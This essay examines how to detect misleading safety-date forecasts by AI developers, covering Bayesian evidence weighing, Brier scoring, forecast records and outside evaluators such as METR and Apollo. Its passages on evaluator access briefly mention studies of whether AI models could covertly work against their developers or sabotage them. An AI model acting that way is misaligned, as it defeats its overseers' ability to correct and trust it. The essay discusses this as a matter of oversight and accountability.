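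Legal exposure seems to have made Anthropic more open about bad news, at least in its filings. Its first filing contained 90 pages of risk warnings, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Such warnings help protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, but other people can cite them in complaints. In the second amendment to its filing, Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The four non-profits quoted that warning in their complaint two days later.

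## How strongly can the combined evidence point to deception?

Combined evidence can make deception probable, but usually only if it includes something an honest forecaster would rarely produce, such as a private estimate that contradicts the public one. Late dates and strong incentives add less, because honest forecasters often have both. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows how much each finding should count.

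### Bayes' rule in odds form

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains how the rule applies to evidence in court. Its simplest version compares two explanations:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In symbols, this is P(H|E)/P(H′|E) = P(E|H)/P(E|H′) × P(H)/P(H′). Here H is strategic misrepresentation, H′ is honest optimism and E is the evidence.

- The **prior odds** are how probable misrepresentation is, compared with honest optimism, before anyone considers the evidence. If the probabilities are 20% and 80%, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25.
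- The **likelihood ratio** is how many times more probable the evidence is if the forecaster was misrepresenting than if the forecaster was honestly optimistic.
- The **posterior odds** make the same comparison after the evidence. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x), provided that no third explanation is possible.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however unusual the evidence is. For example, if only 3% of children who haven't been abused rock back and forth, but 3% of abused children do too, rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, even if honest forecasters' projects seldom take 2.5 times as long as forecast, such a delay suggests lying only if liars' projects run that late more often.

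Researchers can sometimes calculate a likelihood ratio from data. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. The developers did not fully disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The odds that a change weakened a commitment rather than strengthened one are 187 to 54, or 3.5 to 1, and they rise to 4.6 to 1 if the change was not fully disclosed.

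Nobody can calculate a similar ratio for lying about safety dates, because there is no set of forecasts in which the liars are already known. Any ratio for motive is therefore a judgement. The rule is still useful because people who apply it must state that judgement separately for each piece of evidence, so others can challenge it.

### Which evidence best separates the explanations

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, advises analysts to list every explanation first and then judge each item of evidence by its "diagnosticity", or how well it separates them. Ranked in this way, from weakest to strongest, the main kinds of evidence are:

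| Evidence | How an honest optimist could produce it | How much it favours misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| A missed date | Optimists miss most of their dates | Hardly at all |
| Errors all in one direction | Optimism always pushes dates the same way | Hardly at all |
| Failure to learn | Records are poor or the staff keep changing | A little, or more where feedback is quick |
| Errors that follow gains | The most profitable projects may also be the hardest | Somewhat |
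| Different dates for different audiences | One is a target and the other a cautious estimate | Strongly, if both are forecasts for the same work |
| A private estimate that contradicts the public one | It was a worst case, or the speaker never saw it | Very strongly, if it was the speaker's own best estimate |

Forecast errors that mostly go in one direction can look like stronger evidence of deception than they are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, a result as lopsided as theirs would occur less than one time in a thousand. But sincere optimism and lying produce errors in the same direction, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations could still be close to 1.

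Forecast errors that follow what a developer stands to gain help distinguish misrepresentation from ordinary optimism better than from self-deception. In a Munich experiment reported in *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave an intelligence test to participants in groups of four. They told half the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and an honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning a €3 prize.

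The participants who expected to persuade someone were significantly more confident, even though the people they had to persuade would not see their estimates. More confident participants were also more convincing in the interviews. A short test is very different from a company's planning meeting, but it shows that the prospect of gain can change what people privately believe.

Honest optimism is a less likely explanation when a developer tells two audiences different things. Financial analysts have a motive to do this, according to *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024). Earlier research found that analysts often give the public overly optimistic recommendations, which generate trades, while privately giving fund managers useful information. If a developer gives two audiences different dates for the same safeguard, that is stronger evidence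 of deception when the same person gave both dates, since two people may simply have disagreed.

The strength of a private estimate as evidence depends on what we want it to prove. An internal schedule is better evidence of what somebody at the company expected than of what the executive who announced the date knew or intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about DNA, which may show whose blood was at a crime scene without showing who committed the crime.

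It can also be hard to identify who was responsible. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote Martin Wachs's interview with the planner who changed a project's figures to satisfy a local politician. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer passengers than forecast, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff's forecasts and that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake. Someone with only the planner's files might have blamed the planner alone.

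### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an investigator is considering the developer that announced a safeguard for July and delivered it the following April. Before looking at the case, the investigator thinks misrepresentation has a probability of 20% and honest optimism 80%. The investigator then learns three things: the developer missed the date, its past errors were largest when it had most to gain, and the executive had received an internal schedule ending in April before announcing July. All the numbers in this table are invented:

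| Evidence | Probability if misrepresenting | Probability if honestly optimistic | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability of misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| The missed date | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Errors that follow gains | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.45 | 31% |
| The internal schedule | 50% | 5% | 10 | 4.5 | 82% |

The first two findings leave honest optimism more than twice as probable as misrepresentation, but adding the schedule makes misrepresentation more probable. An investigator would need six independent findings with a ratio of 1.5 to match one with a ratio of 10, and findings about the same company are rarely independent.

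Finding no such schedule is also evidence, if someone has searched properly. On these numbers, a full search would find nothing in 50% of cases of misrepresentation and 95% of cases of honest optimism, a ratio of 0.53. The odds of misrepresentation would fall from 0.45 to 0.24, a probability of 19%, so finding nothing would cancel the effect of the first two findings. If the developer refused to let anyone search, the lack of a schedule would not be evidence either way, though the refusal might be.

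The prior of 20% has no firm basis for AI developers. The closest figure comes from *The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2014), a survey of 375 chief financial officers. It estimated that 20% of public companies intentionally misrepresent their earnings in any given period while staying within accounting rules. But a third of those companies make their earnings look worse than they are, so only about 13% of public companies exaggerate, which is the closer comparison for a developer that names an early date. Earnings also differ from safety dates in many ways, including that auditors check them.

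Since the prior is uncertain, the investigator should see how the answer changes with it:

| Prior probability of misrepresentation | After the missed date and the incentive pattern | After the schedule as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 49% |
| 13% | 22% | 73% |
| 20% | 31% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% | 95% |

Some evidence is so strong that the prior hardly matters. In a paternity case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a man had genes that only about one unrelated man in 1,121 would share. Anyone who had put his chance of being the father above about 0.8% should then have put it at 90% or more. The invented schedule is much weaker evidence. Two reasonable people who start at 5% and 50% would still disagree after seeing it. The second person's odds would be 19 times the first's before and after, because the evidence changes both by the same factor.

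### Counting evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each new finding adds information that the earlier ones did not. Courts have made serious mistakes by ignoring this. When Sally Clark was tried in Britain for murdering two of her babies, a paediatrician testified that the chance of a cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this figure and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was 1 in 73 million. But genes or conditions in the home can make a second cot death more likely after a first. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

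An investigator could make the same mistake with documents. Suppose a reporter obtains the April schedule and an email in which a manager repeats its end date. Giving each document a ratio of 10 would raise the odds from 0.45 to 45, a probability of 98%. But if the manager had simply copied the date from the schedule, the email would be no further evidence of when the work would finish, and the probability should stay at 82%. The email could add separate evidence if it proved that the executive had read the schedule.

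Weak evidence can overlap too, but double-counting it distorts the result less than double-counting evidence that looks strong. If the missed July date is one of the errors that make up the incentive pattern, the investigator has already counted it. Removing its separate ratio of 1.2 lowers the final probability only from 82% to 79%.

### Adding self-deception as a third explanation

The 82% figure also depends on the assumption that the executive was either honestly optimistic or lying. Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possible explanations, and this example leaves out an obvious one, self-deception. Suppose self-deception is half as probable as honest optimism at the start, so that the weights are 4 for honest optimism, 2 for self-deception and 1 for lying. The miss and the incentive pattern are as likely under self-deception as under lying, so both explanations get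 the same combined ratio of 1.8.

The schedule is harder to judge because self-deception could make it more or less likely to exist. A self-deceived executive is more likely than an honest optimist to have received bad news and discounted it. But Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others also searched for information in a way that brought them more positive feedback, so a self-deceived executive might never ask for a realistic schedule. The table treats the schedule as three times as probable under self-deception as under honest optimism, but this figure is also invented.

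| Explanation | Starting weight | Ratio for the miss and the incentive pattern | Ratio for the schedule | Final weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12% |
| Self-deception | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 10.8 | 33% |
| Strategic misrepresentation | 1 | 1.8 | 10 | 18 | 55% |

Misrepresentation is still 4.5 times as probable as honest optimism, but its probability has dropped from 82% to 55%, and the chance that the executive was sincere is now 45%. Adding bad luck or a changed plan as possible explanations would lower the probability of misrepresentation further. Reporting only the 4.5 ratio would be accurate, but most readers would misunderstand it.

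### How little a short record can prove

Critics may also compare a developer's stated confidence with its results. Suppose a developer is 70% confident of meeting each of eight goals, and the outcomes are independent. If 70% is the right figure, it should miss 2.4 goals on average, and the chance of a bad record is:

| Misses out of 8 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 3 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 19.4% |
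| 5 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 1.1% |

Missing four of the eight goals would be unremarkable. Missing five would be suspicious, and missing six would be good evidence that the developer's real chance of meeting its goals was below 70%. The six estimates in Anthropic's roadmap are too few even for this test.

 

The test can also miss real overconfidence. A developer whose true chance of meeting each goal was only 50% would miss six or more of the eight goals 14% of the time. With 40 goals, a test that wrongly flagged an accurate developer no more than 5% of the time would catch the overconfident developer nearly 80% of the time.

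Goals at one company are rarely independent, which makes a bad record easier to explain without deception. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a reorganisation causes the developer to miss all eight goals, and that the goals otherwise succeed or fail separately. The developer could be right to give each goal a 70% chance and still miss six or more about 15% of the time, compared with 1.1% if the goals were fully independent.

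A critic who looks at many developers will also find some bad records by chance. If 20 developers each set eight independent goals, and each goal has a 70% chance of being met, the chance that at least one developer misses five or more is about 70%. A critic who then writes only about that developer should mention the other 19.

Even six misses in eight goals would not show whether the developer was sincere. If its real chance of meeting each goal was 30%, there would be a 55% chance of at least six misses, whether its managers sincerely believed the chance of success was 70% or privately knew it was 30%. The likelihood ratio between honest optimism and misrepresentation would therefore be 1. The misses would be strong evidence only that the stated 70% was too high.

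### How sure a journalist, an investor and a regulator need to be

How much proof someone needs depends on what they plan to do and on the harm if they are wrong. In the standard model, acting against a person is justified when the odds of guilt exceed the harm of wrongly acting divided by the harm of wrongly doing nothing. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed deception, the accuser needs the probability of deception to be above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, anything above 50% is enough.

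The cost ratios below are invented, and the last two columns use the probabilities from the example with two explanations:

| Decision | Cost ratio | Probability of deception needed | Is 31% enough? | Is 82% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist writes that the executive lied | 9 | 90% | No | No |
| A regulator fines the developer for lying | 4 | 80% | No | Barely |
| An investor sells the shares | 1/4 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
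| A regulator demands the developer's internal plans | 1/9 | 10% | Yes | Yes |

A false accusation in the press can ruin an executive's reputation, and a later correction may not repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Legal Concept of Evidence* quotes the jurist William Blackstone's dictum that letting ten guilty people escape is better than making one innocent person suffer, and the journalist weighs a false accusation against a missed deception in a similar ratio. To reach 90% from a prior of 20%, the journalist would need a combined likelihood ratio of 36, twice the 18 in the example. Without alleging deception, the journalist can still report a claim that documents can prove, such as "The executive had received a schedule ending in April", and let readers weigh the executive's explanation.

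The evidence should also be specific to the person accused. In a well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict on that figure alone. Some philosophers call this reluctance an unjustified bias against statistics. Even so, a journalist who accused one developer because most developers exaggerate would have the same grounds for accusing every other developer, including the honest ones.

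An investor can act on much weaker evidence, because they can sell shares without accusing anyone. They may lose a large part of their investment if they trust a forecast wrongly, but if they doubt it wrongly they miss only the profit from a good investment. The executive's motive hardly matters for valuing a delayed product, since the delay costs as much whether or not the forecast was sincere. It matters more for deciding whether to believe the executive's other statements.

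A regulator needs to establish motive only if it wants to punish lying. When the example includes self-deception, the probability of misrepresentation is 55%, too low for the fine in the table. But the regulator could still ask what the July date was based on, plan for a later one, or require other protection until the safeguard works. The FTC can already act against an unsupported claim without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Zhu notes that California and the European Union require developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks, whatever the reason for the change.

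A regulator also has to consider how its standard of proof will affect future forecasts. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow proposed setting standards of proof at the level that most benefits society, taking into account their effect on how people behave. If a regulator fined developers on weak evidence of lying, developers might stop publishing dates, and honest ones would have as much reason to stop as dishonest ones. If it required near-certainty before asking for a schedule, a developer could exaggerate with little risk. Setting a low standard for requesting documents and a high one for punishing deception would reduce both problems.

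## What reporting would make a misleading forecast easier to detect?

A misleading forecast is easier to detect if the forecasters wrote down what they expected in checkable terms and outsiders can read it. Few public claims about AI safety allow this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that talk of outside auditors is therefore premature. Cotra was writing mainly about whether humans could lose control of AI systems, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Forecasts about dates are easier to check, because a developer can usually say in advance what would count as finishing.

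### What a forecast record should contain

A usable record of a forecast has seven parts. The table applies them to Anthropic's 2025 goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The details in the middle column are invented.

| Part | Rewritten goal | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable event | The tools flag at least 80 of 100 flaws that outside testers plant in copies of the newest model, and raise false alarms on at most 5 of 100 copies with harmless changes | Arguments about "reliably" and "most" |
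| Date | 31 December 2027 | Doubt about which end of the year "by 2027" means |
| Probability | 15% by the end of 2026, 40% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2029 | Readers mistaking a hope for an expectation |
| Grounds | The tools found 35 of 100 planted flaws in the last trial, and 20 researchers will work on them | A date with nothing behind it |
| Responsible people | The research lead who made the estimate and the executive who approved it, each with their own probability | An executive blaming the staff for a number the executive changed |
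| Frozen first version | A copy lodged with the judge in April 2025, with any revisions added beside it | A developer quietly moving the date |
| Outside judge | An evaluator named in advance, who runs the test and earns the same whatever the result | A developer grading itself |

The rewritten goal is narrower than the original. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the tools could pass the test and still miss most real problems. Anthropic would need to keep the original goal alongside the test, though an auditor could score only the test.

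Freezing the first version of a forecast matters most when somebody pressures the forecaster. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) retells a story from Wachs's interviews about a young American planner who estimated that a light-rail extension would carry 2,000 to 3,000 passengers a day. An elected county supervisor told her to redo the calculation to show 12,000 to 15,000, which he thought the project needed to win a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior to take her off the project and have somebody else "revise" her figures. If she had lodged her estimate with the federal agency before the supervisor saw it, officials would have known that the forecast had grown at least fourfold and could have asked what new evidence supported the increase.

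The same record would help in the hypothetical case of the safeguard announced for July. Suppose the engineer recorded a 10% chance of meeting the July date, the manager 40% and the executive 90%. An investigator could see where the number had changed and whom to ask about it. If the executive had instead recorded 30% and then told customers to count on July, the record would be strong evidence of misrepresentation. But an executive who planned to mislead customers could also record a false number.

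### Scoring the probabilities

A scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to record what they really think. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the safeguard is ready on time | Score if it is late |
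|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Suppose the executive privately gives July a 40% chance. Stating 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. In general, someone who believes q and states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so honesty gives the best expected score.

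That helps only if the executive cares about the score. Suppose each extra 10 percentage points of stated confidence brings in $1 million of sales, or $10 million for the whole range from 0 to 100%. Suppose also that the executive's company loses K for each full point of Brier score, through fines or lost trust. The most profitable exaggeration is then 10/(2K), with K in millions of dollars:

| Cost of one full point (K) | Most profitable exaggeration | What an executive who believes 40% will state |
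|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50 points | 90% |
| $25 million | 20 points | 60% |
| $50 million | 10 points | 50% |
| $100 million | 5 points | 45% |

In this model, a large enough penalty makes the exaggeration too small to matter, though no penalty removes it entirely. If a watchdog publishes the scores but nobody acts on them, the penalty K is close to zero and the executive may as well state 100%. A regulator could raise K by giving less weight to the next forecast from a developer with poor scores.

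Scores also need a benchmark, because some events are easier to predict than others. Flyvbjerg (2007), in *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, recalls that the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil checked his country's weather forecasts and found them less accurate than always predicting that tomorrow would be like today. For safeguards, the equivalent benchmark is the base rate. If only two in ten similar projects finish on time, someone who knows nothing else and always forecasts a 20% chance of finishing on time can expect a score of 0.16. A developer that averages 0.30 on such projects forecasts worse than that person, despite knowing more about its own work.

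Like a run of missed dates, a poor score can't show whether the forecaster was sincere.

### What happened when governments tried this for public works

Flyvbjerg's proposals for public works went well beyond scoring, on the principle that those who make a wrong forecast should bear its consequences. In the 2007 lecture, he called for independent reviews of forecasts, and governments would publish both. Where possible, private investors would have to put up at least a third of the capital without a state guarantee. Forecasters and their employers would help pay for overruns caused by bias or misrepresentation. Those who "consistently and foreseeably" produced deceptive forecasts would face professional and occasionally criminal penalties.

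The criminal penalties would be the hardest to apply fairly. A false forecast may carry the name of a junior planner who replaced a colleague like the one in Wachs's story, while the official who demanded the number may have signed nothing. This is another reason to record who approved a forecast as well as who calculated it.

An independent review can produce a second forecast before anyone commits money. In 2006 Flyvbjerg compared a proposed Dutch railway, the Zuiderzee Line, with 68 earlier rail projects. The promoter expected construction to cost €4.1 billion, but the comparison gave €5.7 billion, or €6.7 billion for an 80% chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg attributed the gap mainly to the promoter leaving out the risk of later scope changes. Similarly, an outside reviewer could publish a second forecast of when an AI developer's safeguard will be ready, and readers could ask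 the developer to justify the difference.

In 2003 the British Treasury required ministries to adopt procedures against optimism bias, and projects that ignored the bias could not get funding. According to Flyvbjerg, the transport department required uplifts, which are upward adjustments to cost estimates, and also made local authorities pay half of any overrun up to a set estimate and all of anything beyond it. In 2007 he thought it too early to say whether such reforms would work. Park later found that British overruns had fallen, which is encouraging. But a local authority that has to pay for overruns may estimate more carefully even without an uplift, so the fall doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

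Norway relied more on outside review. Since 2000 its finance ministry has required independent consultants to check the cost estimates of large state projects before parliament approves a budget. Parliament usually sets a budget that the project should have an 85% chance of staying within. An early evaluation by Concept, a Norwegian research programme that studies the scheme, found that about four-fifths of the first 40 finished projects stayed within budget, which is close enough to 85% that the difference could be chance. This is a good result for calibration, but it excludes any cost growth before parliament's decision, when most of the growth occurred in Sweden. In 2005 Norway added a review at the earlier stage when the government chooses between different kinds of project.

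Reformers can also make forecasts too painful to revise. After several early overruns on the Sydney Opera House, the state parliament required its approval for every further 10% increase in the budget. Flyvbjerg writes that each overrun then set off "an increasingly menacing debate", and that the unrest drove the architect off the project. A developer that expects the same treatment for postponing a date may hide the delay for as long as it can. Whoever judges the forecasts should therefore score the first one but give credit for an early and accurate correction.

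### Who can see developers' private estimates?

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Part of their role would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", and he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

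Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. These terms are better for an auditor than those Jurkovic and colleagues had, since Anthropic could have blocked their October review altogether.

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows why access to private estimates is useful. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more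 informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so this isn't evidence that the company lied. But the statement left out the uncertainty, which mattered because a factor of 2 was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. The estimate was about the speed of research, but an evaluator with similar access could make the same comparison for forecasts of when a safeguard will be ready.

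The public still depends heavily on METR's judgement. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on it "much more than would be ideal". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

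In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original text and another that took the expected changes into account, and advised readers to use the review of the original. A judge should likewise assess a revised forecast by its original text, since a correction shouldn't erase what the developer first wrote.

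*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and he thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. METR runs on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its May review is some evidence that it will criticise a company that cooperates with it. But an evaluator is in a weak position to report that an executive misled the public if the developer can withdraw its access. A law guaranteeing access would fix that problem, but addressing the social ties would require stricter rules on who can do the evaluations.

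OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say so if OpenAI declines to attest.

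The rule on conversations would seriously hinder an audit of forecasts. If an engineer tells an assessor that nobody on the team expects the safeguard before April, and no schedule or message confirms this, the assessor can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something. The rule does protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and it would hinder an audit much less if OpenAI submitted written forecasts in advance.

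The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may extend outside checks to more companies. Its signatories made voluntary commitments in September, including to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist.

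A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the contract lets the auditor read very little. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

| Arrangement | Could an outsider see a private date? | Could the public learn of it? |
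|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, if the date is in the systems METR can use | Yes, unless Anthropic requires a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Possibly, if it comes up in Apollo's work on covert behaviour | With difficulty, if the only source is a conversation |
| Auditors under the Accord | It depends on each contract | It depends on each contract |

Of these, METR's access at Anthropic is the most promising way to detect a misleading date. METR's published reviews have so far covered risk and the speed of research, so it would still have to compare the roadmap with internal schedules. The January standards could make that comparison routine by requiring each company to keep records of its forecasts and show them to its auditor.

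### Would developers find ways around it?

A developer that expects to be scored might forecast only the tasks it is sure to finish. If it gives 99% to ten trivial tasks and completes them all, its average score is a nearly perfect 0.0001. The judge can prevent this by recording its own probabilities before the work begins and giving the developer credit only for doing better. If both say 99%, the developer gets no credit. If the judge gives a difficult filter a 30% chance of being ready on time and the developer gives it 80%, they score 0.49 and 0.04 when it is ready on time. The developer is then credited with the difference, 0.45. The judge should also choose some of the safeguards to be forecast, so that the developer can't leave out the ones most likely to be late.

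Getting developers to give any dates at all is harder. Anthropic has already retired its only dated alignment goal, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the company's looser safety policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a weak reason to refuse to keep a forecast record, because a developer can still change its plans as long as it keeps the old forecast. But a company may not want outsiders to see the dates it missed. Britain responded by refusing funding to projects that ignored the rules. A regulator or a large customer could likewise disregard an unfinished safeguard unless the developer had filed a forecast for it.

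Developers may also have good security reasons for secrecy. Attackers could learn from a public date how long they have before a filter starts working, and the reasons given for the forecast may describe the filter's weaknesses. These risks don't justify hiding the forecast from the judge, who could publish it once the filter is running. If the developer doesn't trust the judge with the details, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would change if anyone altered the text. The judge would have to count the hashes, because a developer could otherwise publish hashes of ten forecasts with different dates and reveal only the one that came true.

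Developers will still redact some material, but an outside reviewer can check whether the redactions are reasonable. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). A reviewer of safety forecasts could do the same, and could insist that dates and probabilities stay visible even when the technical reasons for them are redacted.

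A manager may want an ambitious date because it makes people work faster. A record can hold both a target and a forecast: "Our target is July. We think there is a 20% chance of finishing by then and an 80% chance of finishing by next April." If the manager thinks some staff may try less hard once they read that July is unlikely, the judge can keep the forecast confidential until July has passed. But a regulator who asks when the safeguard will be ready should get the forecast. If the regulator relied on a target that the manager expected to miss, the public would go without protection for longer than the regulator had planned.
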